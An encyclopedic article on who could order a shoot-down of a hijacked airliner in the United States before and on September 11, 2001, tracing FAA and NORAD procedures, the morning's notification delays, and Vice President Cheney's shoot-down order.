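# Shoot-down authority over hijacked airliners since September 11, 2001

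## Who could order force against a hijacked airliner before September 11

Shoot-down authority is the power to order a military pilot to destroy a civil aircraft in flight. Who holds it became an urgent question on September 11, 2001, when nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field after its passengers fought back. Almost three thousand people died. A few days later, Vice President Richard Cheney said publicly that Air Force pilots might now have to shoot down an airliner full of American citizens.

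The United States has since delegated the power to give that order to military commanders. Germany's parliament passed a law in 2005 allowing such an order, but the constitutional court struck down the provision a year later. Whoever decides may have only minutes and may not be sure what the aircraft is doing. Shooting it down would kill innocent passengers and crew to protect people on the ground.

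Before the attacks, the American government had no agreed procedure for ordering force against a hijacked airliner. It had a procedure for following one at a distance, and separate air defense rules that seem to have been written for an attack from abroad.

### The agencies

Two agencies watched American airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a civilian agency, regulated the safety and security of civil aviation. Many of its controllers worked in 22 large control centers around the country, keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. The centers reported to regional offices, which reported to headquarters in Washington. A separate command center in Herndon, Virginia, oversaw the daily flow of traffic. According to the 9/11 Commission staff's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, the centers often made decisions independently of one another, so controllers in Cleveland did not necessarily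 know what controllers in Boston knew.

A controller follows an airliner mainly through its transponder, an onboard device that transmits the aircraft's identity and altitude. If someone switches the transponder off, radar can still pick up an echo from the aircraft, which controllers call a primary return, but it doesn't include the identity or altitude. Controllers at the centers usually kept primary returns off their screens, though they could change the settings to see them.

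The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that defends the continent's airspace, would normally supply any fighters. Orders ran from NORAD headquarters in Colorado Springs, under General Ralph Eberhart, to the Continental Region in Florida, which covered the contiguous United States under Major General Larry Arnold. All four hijackings took place in the area of one of the three sectors below the region, the Northeast Air Defense Sector (NEADS) in Rome, New York, which Colonel Robert Marr commanded.

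By then NORAD had shrunk to a small fraction of its former size. The United States and Canada set it up in 1957 to stop Soviet bombers coming over the North Pole, and by 1960 it had about twelve hundred interceptors. In *The First 109 Minutes*, the Air Force historian Priscilla Jones (2011) wrote that the number fell to about three hundred by the mid-1970s, as the Soviet Union came to rely on missiles, and that further cuts followed after the Soviet Union broke up. In 1993 General Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that the country no longer needed a large, dedicated air defense force. Congress's auditors agreed the next year.

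In September 2001 seven alert sites remained in the United States, each with two fighters ready to take off at once on order. NEADS could call on two of them, Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod and Langley Air Force Base in Virginia. None of the sites was in the immediate New York or Washington areas, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*. The armed forces had many other fighters around the country, but these did not belong to NORAD, and their units would have needed time to arm and crew them.

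The National Military Command Center (NMCC) is the Pentagon operations room that links political leaders to military commanders. Its deputy director for operations handled requests between the FAA and NORAD.

### From the cockpit to the secretary of defense

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the military half of the hijack procedure in *Aircraft Piracy (Hijacking) and Destruction of Derelict Airborne Objects* (2001), which gave instructions to the NMCC and to commanders. They issued it on June 1, 2001, to replace a 1997 version. The listed changes are minor, such as adding drones to a list of drifting objects and moving a summary of the statutes, so the timing, three months before the attacks, means little. The document treated hijacking as a crime. The head of the FAA had "exclusive responsibility" for directing law enforcement against it in American jurisdiction, and the military would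 help when the FAA asked.

The airline pilot would report a hijacking by saying so over the radio, using a coded expression, or setting the transponder to 7500, the universal code for a hijacking in progress. The code made the word HIJACK flash in the flight's data at the control center. The controller then asked the pilot to verify the code, asked no further questions that might make matters worse, cleared the airspace ahead and told a supervisor. The supervisor told the center's operations manager, and a request for military help could begin only at that level. The center sent the request through a regional operations center to the hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters, who was the director of the FAA's Office of Civil Aviation Security or a designate. If the hijacking was confirmed, the coordinator called the NMCC and asked for a military escort.

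At the NMCC, the deputy director for operations had to determine whether police or commercial sources could reasonably help instead. If they could not, the deputy director asked NORAD or another command whether it had suitable aircraft, and forwarded the request to the secretary of defense for approval. The approval went back to the NMCC, then through NORAD headquarters and the Continental Region to the sector, which launched the fighters. The NMCC also told the hijack coordinator which squadron had been assigned and allowed the FAA to deal directly with the military unit. The process involved ten people or offices between the pilot of the airliner and the pilot of the fighter, and it went through the NMCC twice.

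The Joint Chiefs allowed one exception to the secretary's approval, for "immediate responses", a term from the Department of Defense's *Military Assistance to Civil Authorities* (1997). Under that directive, a commander could act at once on a spoken request, in "imminently serious conditions", to save lives or limit great damage to property, and report up the chain afterwards. This seems to fit a sector that launches fighters because a controller has telephoned for help. It is much less clear whether the exception also covered opening fire. The directive required the secretary's approval for responses to terrorism and for any support that would end in lethal force. Using troops against terrorism at home required the president's authorization as well. But the directive also said that nothing in it prevented commanders from using their emergency authority. That sentence could mean that a commander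 facing a catastrophe was exempt from these limits, or it could be only a reminder about floods and explosions, since the emergency authority came from a directive on civil emergencies.

### What the escort was for

The FAA's *Special Military Operations* (1998), the order that governed such flights, gave the fighters sent through this chain three tasks: to track the hijacked aircraft, report anything unusual, and help search and rescue in an emergency. Controllers would steer the fighter in from the rear to a point five miles directly behind the airliner, and the model instruction to the pilot included the words "Remain out of sight from cockpit or cabin". Controllers were to talk to the escort on a frequency that the hijackers could not overhear. If the airliner approached an American airport to land, the fighter was to wait outside the airspace around the airport. The FAA revised the order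 in July 2001, but Jones found that the later version listed the same three tasks and did not mention shooting anything down.

In an air defense interception, by contrast, the fighter closes on an aircraft to identify it, turn it away or, as a last resort, destroy it. The procedure did not provide for that. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed military personnel to supply interception, surveillance, transport, equipment and communications, but explicitly prohibited them from using military aircraft "as platforms for gunfire or the use of other weapons against suspected hijackers".

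The word "intercept" does appear in that list of permitted support, so the ban needs to be read carefully. It appears in the same paragraph as a ban on taking part in searches, seizures and arrests, and seems meant to keep soldiers out of police work. It probably tells us little about what was supposed to happen if an airliner were diving at a city, because it does not seem to have been written with that case in mind. The same instruction did contain a procedure for destroying things in the air with the secretary of defense's approval. It covered runaway balloons, kites, rockets and drones, all unmanned.

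Some of the people who would have flown or directed these escorts thought they were of little use. The commander of one of the bases that launched fighters on September 11 told investigators that military personnel used to joke that an escort's purpose was "plotting the wreckage".

### The assumptions behind the procedure

The last real test of the procedure came on February 11, 1993, when a twenty-year-old man with a starter's pistol hijacked Lufthansa Flight 592 soon after it left Frankfurt for Cairo and Addis Ababa. He made the pilot fly to New York after refueling in Hanover. According to Jones, the NEADS commander learned of the hijacking from a news broadcast. Marr, then in the sector's operations section, told the FAA that it needed to send a request up its own chain, and warned the military chain to expect one. The White House at first opposed involving NEADS but agreed several hours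 later. F-15s from Otis, and later F-16s from Atlantic City, took off to follow the airliner. Marr recalled that it "took over six hours to gain an initial tail on this occasion". The Otis pilots stayed out of sight about ten miles behind, then closed to about five miles as the airliner neared New York. It landed safely at Kennedy airport, and the hijacker surrendered to the FBI.

Six hours did no harm, because the flight lasted most of a day and its pilot was at the controls throughout. The staff of the 9/11 Commission later identified three things that the procedure took for granted, and the Lufthansa case satisfied all of them:

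- The hijacked aircraft would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear.
- There would be time to work through the FAA's and NORAD's chains of command.
- The hijacking would take the traditional form, with hijackers who wanted something other than to turn the aircraft into a guided missile.

The training of controllers and airline crews rested on the same assumptions as the written orders. The FAA's hijack courses taught controllers to expect confirmation from the pilot. Without it, a controller who lost both radio contact and the transponder signal would have suspected a grave equipment failure or a crash, and would have spent several minutes trying the radio, the airline and nearby aircraft before raising a wider alarm. John Werth, a controller with thirty years' experience, said "you can't do anything with the aircraft unless he talks to you". Controllers had spent their careers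 keeping aircraft apart, and in training they apparently never practiced guiding a fighter to intercept another aircraft. Airline crews were also taught to expect a hijacker who wanted to survive.

There was evidence before 2001 that hijackers might use an airliner as a weapon. In 1974 Samuel Byck tried to hijack a Delta flight, intending to crash it into the White House. In December 1994 four Algerian militants seized an Air France jet and, at Marseille, demanded about three times the fuel it needed to reach Paris. French investigators learned that the hijackers had planned to blow it up over Paris or crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In the spring of 2001 the FAA's security office raised the possibility of suicide hijackings in a briefing for airlines and airports, but added that it had no indication that any group was considering one. The agency did not change the hijacking procedure to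 allow for such attacks.

### Whose order a shoot-down needed

Before September 11, the common understanding was that only the National Command Authority, meaning the president and the secretary of defense or their lawful substitutes, could order fire on a hijacked airliner. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets* describes the normal chain for orders to engage a target as running from the president to the secretary of defense and on from there.

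In August 2003 Richard Ben-Veniste, a member of the 9/11 Commission, asked where this authority was written down. The staff replied in a *Memorandum for the Record*, now declassified with some passages blacked out, that they could not find a statute. A Pentagon lawyer told them that nothing in Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, addressed the point, and that any written authority would probably be in the papers of the National Security Council. The Commission's general counsel had reached much the same view. Two staff members thought the power followed from the president's position as commander in chief and the oath of office. That is a respectable constitutional argument that the president could give the order, but it does not show that nobody else could.

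Two sets of rules of engagement were in effect. These standing instructions govern when, against whom and on whose order force may be used. The Joint Chiefs' general rules of January 2000 allowed the National Command Authority to declare a force hostile. The most senior commanders could also do so within their own areas, and for this purpose they included the commander of NORAD's US element. But these rules covered military attacks on the United States and operations abroad. For peacetime operations on American territory, commanders were to follow rules on the use of force set case by case.

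NORAD's own rules, last amended in September 1999, had three levels tied to the defense readiness condition (DEFCON), a scale that runs from 5, the least urgent, to 1, the most urgent.

| Rules in force | When they applied | Power to declare a force hostile or order fire |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | DEFCON 5 and 4 | NORAD's commander could declare forces hostile and order engagements |
| Transition | DEFCON 3, 2 and 1 | Certain officers, whose identity is blacked out, had emergency authority to do so if they judged an actual attack to be under way |
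| Wartime | On the order of NORAD's commander at DEFCON 1, or at any DEFCON after certain declarations | Details largely blacked out |

Even in peacetime, General Eberhart appears to have had engagement authority, the power to order fire on a particular aircraft. The definition of a hostile force was broad enough to cover hijackers, since it included civilians and terrorists, "with or without national designation", who had committed a hostile act or shown hostile intent.

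Even a region or sector commander could bring the wartime rules into force in his own area by declaring an air defense warning "red". He could do this whenever he judged that the situation required it, whatever the DEFCON. On paper, officers at the level of Arnold and Marr might therefore have been able to order fire without calling Washington, although the blacked-out passages may contain conditions on this.

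The 9/11 Commission staff thought that the NORAD text seemed to be written with an offshore attack in mind, but found no wording that excluded an attack from within. They concluded that shoot-down authority "may have existed at a level below the NCA", depending on how people interpreted the developing situation. They called the paper preliminary and had not yet seen the transcript of the military's main conference call on September 11.

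I would not lean on the memorandum for more than that, a reader might fairly say, and the caution is sound.

Under the memorandum's reading, the authority to use force depended on the hijackers' purpose, which somebody would have had to judge from a radar screen. The Joint Chiefs had forbidden gunfire against an airliner whose hijackers wanted money or a flight to Cuba, which was a police matter. But an airliner on its way to hit a building was arguably a hostile force, and NORAD's commander could order its destruction. Neither the hijack instruction nor the declassified parts of NORAD's rules contained criteria for deciding when a hijacking had become an attack.

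Exercises before 2001 had not tested shoot-down authority. Planners generally understood that a shoot-down needed approval from the National Command Authority, meaning the president or the secretary of defense. They also assumed that the aircraft would come from outside the United States, which would leave time to identify it, launch fighters and reach one of them.

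## The morning of September 11: how late the warnings came

All four aircraft hijacked on September 11 took off from American airports, contrary to the planners' assumption. NEADS never had more than nine minutes' warning of an impact, and it learned of the fourth hijacking only after the aircraft had crashed. The 9/11 Commission staff worked out the times below from radar data, tapes and logs.

| Flight | FAA staff suspected trouble | NEADS heard | Impact | Warning |
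|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:25 | 8:37:52 | 8:46:40 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:53 | 9:03 | 9:03:02 | None |
| American 77 | 8:56, as a probable crash; by 9:21, as a possible hijacking | 9:34, as missing; 9:36, as an unidentified aircraft | 9:37:46 | 1 to 2 minutes |
| United 93 | 9:32 (9:34 at headquarters) | 10:07 | 10:03:11 | None; the report came 4 minutes after the crash |

Jones estimates how long the FAA took to notify NEADS after it first believed a flight was in distress. She counts about 13 minutes for American 11, 8 to 10 for United 175, 34 to 38 for American 77 and 33 for United 93. The delay grew to more than half an hour for the last two flights, even though people could by then see on television that the country was under attack.

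### The first two aircraft

American 11 left Boston for Los Angeles at about 8:00. At 8:13 its pilots acknowledged an instruction to turn, but sixteen seconds later they did not answer an instruction to climb. Peter Zalewski, the controller, checked his own radio, tried the emergency frequency and the airline, and had other pilots call the plane. At 8:21 the transponder signal stopped. Zalewski told his supervisor that something was seriously wrong, but neither man suspected a hijacking, and they followed the procedure they had been taught for an aircraft with a dead radio.

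The longest warning of the morning was partly luck, because a hijacker's mistake alerted controllers at the FAA's Boston center. At 8:24 a man in the cockpit, probably Mohammed Atta, tried to address the passengers but pressed the wrong button and transmitted on the controllers' frequency. Zalewski could not make out the first sentence, "We have some planes", but a second message, telling everybody not to move, convinced him that it was a hijacking. Terry Biggio, the center's operations manager, later doubted that his staff would have recognized a hijacking without those messages.

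Boston's managers notified their regional office and the FAA Command Center in Herndon, which told headquarters at 8:32. Under the prescribed procedure, headquarters should then have asked the NMCC for an escort, but it did not. At 8:34 Daniel Bueno, a Boston supervisor, bypassed the procedure and called an FAA radar facility at Otis. His center also tried to reach the alert site at Atlantic City, not knowing it had closed. Bueno's colleague Joseph Cooper then reached NEADS directly.

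The technician who answered the call asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" NORAD had an exercise planned for that morning. General Eberhart testified at the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004) that the confusion caused a delay of thirty seconds at most, and that the exercise helped because more people were already at their posts. The tape of the call supports his estimate of the delay, since Cooper answered the technician's question in one sentence.

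Finding the aircraft was much harder. NEADS technicians needed either a transponder code or a latitude and longitude. With the transponder off, they had to pick out one primary return among thousands. They could have helped Boston determine the aircraft's altitude, because their equipment could measure it without a transponder signal. According to Jones, the Boston staff badly wanted the altitude, but most of them did not know NEADS could measure it.

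Colonel Marr ordered the two Otis pilots to battle stations, which meant strapping into their cockpits and waiting. He then called General Arnold, who approved a scramble. The order went out less than a minute before American 11 hit the North Tower, and the two F-15s took off at 8:53. NEADS had no target to give them, so they circled in military airspace off Long Island. They did not set up a combat air patrol over Manhattan until 9:25.

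Nine minutes of warning would have been too little to intercept the plane in any case. The fighters took off fifteen minutes after Boston's call to NEADS and still had about 153 miles to cover.

David Bottiglia, a controller at the New York center, was handling both American 11 and United 175. He was searching for American 11, which had just crashed, when United 175's transponder code changed twice at 8:47. He noticed the change at 8:51, and two minutes later he told a colleague that he feared a hijacking. The controller in charge told a manager at about 8:55, and the manager tried to reach the regional managers. They "refused to be disturbed" because they were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably American 11.

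The regional managers look bad here, but they were following the procedure, and nothing in it suggested that there might be a second hijacking. Just after 9:01, a New York manager told Herndon that the military had to get involved. New York reached NEADS at 9:03, about when the aircraft struck the South Tower.

### American 77 and the phantom American 11

American 77 left Dulles airport, near Washington, at 8:20. It turned slightly off course at 8:54, and two minutes later it disappeared from the screens at the FAA's Indianapolis center. The controller looked for a primary return and found none. FAA radar was detecting the aircraft, but the center's screens did not display the return for eight minutes and thirteen seconds. The 9/11 Commission staff attributed this to the way the software processed radar data and to poor coverage in the area. When the return appeared at 9:05, the aircraft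 was flying east, but the controller and two managers were looking west and southwest, along its planned route. The managers did not tell other controllers to switch on their primary returns and help search.

Nobody at Indianapolis yet knew what had happened in New York. Herndon had set up a conference call about American 11 with the Boston, New York and Cleveland centers, but left out Indianapolis because the aircraft was not heading toward it. The controller therefore concluded that American 77 had suffered a massive electrical or mechanical failure and crashed. At 9:08 his center asked an Air Force rescue office at Langley to look out for a downed aircraft. Two armed fighters stood ready at Langley, and a minute later NEADS put them on battle stations for an unrelated reason.

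By 9:21 staff at Herndon and Indianapolis feared that American 77 had been hijacked. Indianapolis had told its regional office about the lost contact at 9:09, but the news did not reach headquarters until 9:24. Neither headquarters nor Herndon asked the surrounding centers to search for an unidentified radar return, although Herndon did alert controllers at Dulles, who spotted one at 9:32 moving fast toward Washington. By then American 77 had flown east for most of the 36 minutes in which nobody knew where it was.

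NEADS heard none of this. At 9:21 Boston called and mistakenly reported that American 11 was still in the air and heading for Washington, so some other aircraft must have hit the tower. Boston had heard this from FAA headquarters, and the 9/11 Commission staff never found out where headquarters got it. Between the two impacts in New York, the FAA had already told NEADS that it could not confirm that American 11 had crashed.

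Major Kevin Nasypany, who ran the NEADS operations floor, wanted fighters around Baltimore, between the supposed American 11 and the capital. He had asked to launch the Langley pair after the second impact, but Marr had kept them on the ground because he feared that all four of his alert fighters would run out of fuel at once. This time Marr and Arnold agreed. Three F-16s, one of them armed only with its gun, were airborne at 9:30.

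The fighters had been ordered to fly north but flew east over the Atlantic. The scramble order did not give the target's location or distance. A standard flight plan, meant to get jets clear of local traffic, sent them 60 miles due east, and the lead pilot and a controller mistakenly thought it replaced the earlier order.

At 9:34 NEADS telephoned the FAA's Washington center to ask about American 11. A manager there mentioned that the FAA had also lost American 77, but he did not call it a hijacking and had no position to give. Two minutes later Boston reported an unidentified aircraft six miles from the White House. Nasypany took control of the airspace from the FAA to clear a path for the Langley fighters, found out where they were, and ordered them back at supersonic speed, saying, "I don't care how many windows you break." American 77 hit the Pentagon at 9:37:46, when the fighters were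 about 150 miles away. The only military crew to see American 77 was flying an unarmed cargo aircraft that controllers at Reagan Airport had asked to follow it.

Jones counts the warning for American 77 from the 9:34 call, which reported only that the aircraft was missing, and gets three minutes and 46 seconds. The Commission staff counts from the 9:36 report and gets one or two minutes. The staff's figure seems fairer, because the military could not send a fighter after an aircraft without knowing where it was.

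The phantom flight may have done less harm that morning than one would think. Without it, the Langley fighters might still have been on the ground at 9:36, and NEADS would have had no reason to make the call in which it learned that American 77 was missing. The phantom flight did much more harm later, when officials explained why the fighters had taken off.

NEADS soon had another false alarm. Boston's managers had noticed that the first two hijacked aircraft were both Boeing 767s that had left Boston on transcontinental flights. Delta 1989 fitted that description, so at 9:41 the managers reported it as a possible hijacking. The guess was reasonable but wrong. The Delta crew was talking to controllers and never switched off the transponder. The plane's changes of course might have looked suspicious, but controllers were steering it away from United 93.

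Because the transponder was working, NEADS could follow Delta 1989 all the way, and it asked air bases in Michigan and Ohio for fighters. The Michigan pair was already flying but had used up its ammunition in training. Nasypany asked his superiors what the pilots should do if the aircraft turned out to be hijacked. According to Jones, Nasypany got no answer while the attacks lasted. Delta 1989 landed safely in Cleveland.

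### United 93: nobody asks for fighters

United 93 left Newark at 8:42, more than forty minutes late, and so was still flying normally when the second tower was hit. Within minutes, Boston's operations manager told controllers to warn every pilot in the center's airspace to secure the cockpit, and Boston asked Herndon to send the same warning nationwide. The 9/11 Commission staff found no evidence that Herndon's managers told any center to issue the warning, and two of the officials in charge there testified that they had never heard of the request. A United dispatcher sent his own warning, and the captain of United 93 wrote back at 9:26 asking him to confirm it, two minutes before the hijackers attacked.

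The FAA understood the hijacking of United 93 faster than it had understood that of American 77. John Werth, the Cleveland controller, heard a struggle and screaming on the radio and then, at 9:32, a voice saying there was a bomb on board. By 9:34, FAA headquarters knew about the hijacking, 29 minutes before the plane crashed.

At about 9:36 Cleveland asked Herndon whether anybody had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base itself. Herndon replied that the decision belonged to much more senior FAA officials, who were already working on it. Herndon kept headquarters informed over the next quarter of an hour, reporting at 9:46 and again at 9:48 that United 93 was 29 minutes from Washington. At 9:49 somebody at Herndon asked headquarters about fighters and suggested that a decision was needed within about ten minutes. Headquarters replied, "Uh, God, I don't know," and then said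 that "everybody just left the room". At 9:53, ten minutes before the aircraft crashed, headquarters reported that the deputy director for air traffic services was discussing fighters with Monte Belger, the acting deputy administrator.

Headquarters never made the request. At 10:07 Cleveland's military liaison called NEADS with the aircraft's last known position, not knowing that it had already crashed. NEADS searched for it until 10:15, when the Washington center said that it was down. The NEADS caller asked when it had landed, and the center replied that it had not.

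The testimony suggests that several people thought somebody else had told the military. Benedict Sliney, the national operations manager at Herndon, said he understood that the control center handling a hijacking was responsible for notifying the military and had done so each time. Belger believed the NMCC was listening to the FAA's own hijacking conference call, which had begun at 9:20. The NMCC had always listened to such calls in his thirty years at the agency, and he did not check. Participants from the FAA and the Defense Department later told the 9/11 Commission staff that this call played no part in coordinating the response.

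The Pentagon was running its own conference call, but equipment problems and difficulty finding secure telephone numbers kept the FAA off it until 10:17. The FAA official who then joined had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to decision-makers. At about 9:48, someone at the White House asked on the call about further hijackings, and the NMCC's deputy director for operations mentioned Delta 1989. At almost the same time, Herndon was telling FAA headquarters how far United 93 was from Washington.

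The hijack coordinator at FAA headquarters was responsible for asking the military for help. At the hearing, Commissioner Slade Gorton read out a note in which staff reported that most managers there remembered little or nothing of their duties in a hijacking, and that it was hard to find two witnesses who named the same coordinator. Belger and Jeff Griffith, a former deputy director of air traffic control, disagreed and told the 9/11 Commission that the responsible staff knew what to do. That may be true of the field offices, where annual training covered hijackings, but it is difficult to believe of headquarters, given what happened with United 93. The military also shares some of the blame, since the Commission's staff found no evidence that NORAD's top commanders tried to coordinate with their counterparts at FAA headquarters during the attacks.

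### The people who skipped steps

Much of what worked that morning came from people who acted before their superiors had decided anything. The clearest case is Boston's direct calls, which gave NEADS its only usable notice of a real hijacking. Word of the calls also reached the Otis pilots, Timothy Duffy and Daniel Nash, who had already put on their flight gear and were driving to their jets when the order to battle stations arrived. Marr thought that giving the order early saved about another three minutes.

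Arnold told Marr to "go ahead and scramble the airplanes, and we'd get permission later". This was probably a smaller breach than it sounds. Arnold told the 9/11 Commission that he had the authority to order a scramble but needed clearance from above to intercept a hijacked airliner. So he sent the fighters to military airspace, where they were already allowed to fly, and called NORAD headquarters, which said it would get the clearance.

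At Herndon, a manager asked headquarters whether it wanted to stop all takeoffs nationwide. While executives discussed the idea, the Command Center ordered the ground stop at 9:25. After learning from television at 9:42 that an aircraft had hit the Pentagon, Sliney ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had given such an order before, and it was his first day in the job. About 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident. Sliney testified that he believed he had the authority because his staff routinely used smaller ground stops, and Belger agreed with him. Sliney credited the landing order to the supervisors and specialists around him, who had been looking for what more they could do.

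These decisions were also fairly easy to reverse, since fighters can land again and a grounded airline can resume its flights. They are therefore a poor guide to how the same people would have handled an order to fire. But a request for fighters to follow United 93 would have been just as easy to reverse, and nobody made it. Cleveland offered to do what Boston had done an hour earlier, but unlike Boston, it asked for permission first.

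### How the record came to be corrected

For more than two years the public had a different account of these events. In May 2003 NORAD officials testified to the Commission that the FAA had reported the hijacking of United 93 to NEADS at 9:16 and that of American 77 at 9:24. They said the Langley fighters had taken off in response to one or both reports. By that account, the military would have had 47 minutes to deal with United 93 and 14 to deal with American 77.

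None of this was correct. At 9:16 the hijackers had not yet attacked the crew of United 93. A NEADS log recorded a hijacking at 9:24, but the tail number, N334AA, was American 11's, and the entry referred to the false report that American 11 was still in the air. Tapes from NEADS and FAA centers, and written logs from three levels of NORAD, all showed that NEADS had scrambled the Langley fighters in response to that report. The 9/11 Commission staff noted that no public timeline or statement from the FAA or the Defense Department had mentioned it.

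Arnold had testified in 2003 that the fighters took off because of United 93. When he testified under oath to the 9/11 Commission in June 2004, he said of that account, "I was wrong." He said that he had not known of the NEADS tapes, which the staff could play only with a contractor's help, and that he had been trying to reconstruct his reasons from memory. Commissioner Jamie Gorelick replied that she was holding four logs from different headquarters that plainly recorded the phantom flight. Another commissioner, Bob Kerrey, wondered whether the military had been "taking a bullet for the FAA". Eberhart, who had written to the Commission in March 2004 to accept its timeline, denied any such plan.

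Jones attributes the early errors to the speed of the attacks, the conflicting reports and the pressure to prevent another attack. That is plausible for the first few weeks, and Arnold's account of his own memory is believable too. It is less clear why the mistake lasted until 2003 even though the logs contradicted it, but this is far from proof that anybody meant to deceive. Whatever their cause, the false times made the military look slow to respond to warnings it had never received, and suggested that it had been ready to stop United 93.

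At the same hearing, Commissioner James Thompson asked whether fighters could have shot down the airliners if everything had gone right. Eberhart answered that they could have if the FAA had told NORAD as soon as it knew. His answer is hard to accept for American 11. If Boston had called NEADS at 8:25 and the fighters had still taken fifteen minutes to get airborne, they would have needed to average about 1,400 miles an hour to reach New York in time. Their pilots would also have been chasing what everybody still thought was an ordinary hijacking, and Eberhart himself stressed that a commander needs to see a hostile act before firing. His answer is more convincing for United 93. When FAA headquarters learned of that hijacking at 9:34, two aircraft had already hit the World Trade Center and the Langley fighters had been in the air for four minutes.

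## The shoot-down order and why it never reached the NORAD pilots

Vice President Cheney authorized fighters to shoot down a hijacked airliner at about 10:12, about nine minutes after United 93 had crashed. NEADS read the order at 10:31, but its officers did not pass it on to their pilots. At 10:42, fighters outside NORAD's control began taking off from a base near Washington with permission to fire.

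### In the White House shelter

Secret Service agents hurried Cheney out of his office just before 9:36, after controllers warned of the aircraft that later hit the Pentagon. In the tunnel to the underground shelter, he stopped to phone President Bush and urged him not to return to Washington. Notes from that morning show that they were still talking at 9:55. The 9/11 Commission concluded that Cheney entered the shelter's conference room shortly before 10:00, perhaps at 9:58. At 9:59 the White House asked the military for a combat air patrol over the capital.

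Cheney remembered calling Bush again as soon as he was in the room. He felt that a patrol was useless unless its pilots knew whether they were allowed to shoot at an aircraft that would not turn away, and he said Bush agreed. Nobody has found a written record of this call.

At 10:02 the Secret Service began telling the shelter about an aircraft heading for Washington. It was United 93, which crashed a minute later. The FAA was giving the Secret Service the aircraft's position, apparently from a display of its projected path instead of its radar return. That display continued to show the aircraft approaching Washington after it had crashed.

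Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that the aircraft was 80 miles out and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney's chief of staff, Scooter Libby, said that Cheney agreed "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing". A few minutes later the aide returned, said that the aircraft was 60 miles out and asked again. Cheney again said yes. Commander Anthony Barnes, who carried messages between the conference room and the officers on the telephone to the Pentagon, recalled in an oral history on the website Bunk that he repeated the question to be sure.

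Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, suggested that Cheney call Bush to confirm the order. A log shows a two-minute call at 10:18. At 10:20, on Air Force One, the press secretary, Ari Fleischer, recorded that Bush had told him he had authorized a shoot-down if necessary.

### Whether Bush approved beforehand

Bush and Cheney both told the Commission that Bush had approved the order before Cheney gave it. The commissioners questioned them together in the Oval Office on April 29, 2004, and nobody recorded the meeting, according to The Intercept (2022). The only known official record is *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States* (2022), a summary by Philip Zelikow, the Commission's executive director. *9/11 Commission's 2004 Interview of Bush and Cheney Declassified* (Han, 2022) reports that a government panel released the summary ten years after receiving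 an appeal for its release.

According to Zelikow, Cheney said that Bush gave the approval before 10:00, in their third call that morning, and that he had reached the shelter at about 9:40 or 9:45. The arrival time is almost certainly wrong, because Cheney also said that his wife walked with him from the tunnel to the shelter, and the Secret Service did not log her arrival at the White House until 9:52. Bush remembered telling Cheney, "You have the authority to shoot down an airplane." When a commissioner pressed both men about the timing, Bush replied, "Look, he didn't give orders without my permission."

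Two other people in the shelter partly supported them. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, sat next to Cheney. She heard him tell Bush that the patrols were up and that "they're going to want to know what to do", and then say "Yes sir." She thought this was perhaps five minutes after they came in. Cheney's military aide also believed that Cheney had spoken to Bush just after entering the room, but did not hear what they said.

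The evidence on the other side is mostly an absence of records. Libby and Lynne Cheney were both taking notes, but neither recorded the call. Bolten had not heard any earlier discussion of the subject with Bush, so he wanted Cheney to call. The Los Angeles Times reported that Lee Hamilton, the Commission's vice chair, told reporters the only evidence was the two leaders' own statements. That is a little too harsh because it leaves out Rice and the aide, although neither heard Bush's side of the conversation.

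Some evidence also comes from a video conference run by Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism adviser, from another part of the White House. At 10:03 its participants discussed the need for rules of engagement, and Clarke reported that they were asking Bush for authority to shoot down aircraft. Confirmation reached them at 10:25, according to the 9/11 Commission. At 10:03 Clarke evidently did not think Bush had already given permission, but he was not in the shelter and may not have known.

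The missing record does not prove much, because the line between the shelter and Air Force One kept cutting out and the Commission said its sources for the call were incomplete. Most likely, Bush and Cheney did speak shortly after 9:58 and Bush approved a general rule for the patrol. Nobody had yet asked to fire on a particular aircraft. This would explain why both men remembered an authorization and why Bolten still thought Bush should hear that Cheney had used it. But this account relies heavily on Rice's memory.

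Bush's memory is less helpful, because he also placed a conversation about rules of engagement around the time he boarded Air Force One, which left at about 9:54. American RadioWorks' *The Shootdown Order* points out that the Commission's report mentions no discussion of a shoot-down in the leaders' earlier calls.

### A vice president's place in the chain

The timing matters because Cheney probably had no power to give the order himself. The Joint Chiefs' rules allowed lawful substitutes to act as the National Command Authority, but a vice president takes over only if the president dies, leaves office or cannot serve, and Bush was alive and reachable by telephone. Cheney could therefore act only as Bush's messenger or deputy. If Bush had approved the order in the earlier call, Cheney was carrying out a presidential decision. Otherwise, the order had no clear legal basis for several minutes,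 until Bush confirmed it at 10:18.

The order also bypassed Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld, who would normally have passed it on. Rumsfeld had gone to the Pentagon parking lot to help with the rescue. He spoke to Bush briefly after 10:00, but they did not discuss shooting down aircraft, and he did not reach the NMCC until shortly before 10:30. At 10:39 Cheney told him on the Pentagon's conference call that he had authorized fighters to take out hijacked aircraft "pursuant to the president's instructions". Rumsfeld asked whom Cheney had given that direction to and whether the pilots had it. Cheney said they did, and that he understood they had "already taken a couple of aircraft out". In fact, the NORAD pilots had not received the order, and no fighter had shot down an aircraft.

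At the 9/11 Commission's hearing in June 2004, Commissioner John Lehman asked General Richard Myers who had been in charge that morning, because the Commission had been unable to find out. Myers, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2001, answered that he was only an adviser, outside the chain of command. He said that Rumsfeld came next after the president in that chain, and that Eberhart and Arnold had been at their posts. But when the order came over the conference call, Eberhart was on his way to NORAD's operations center in Cheyenne Mountain.

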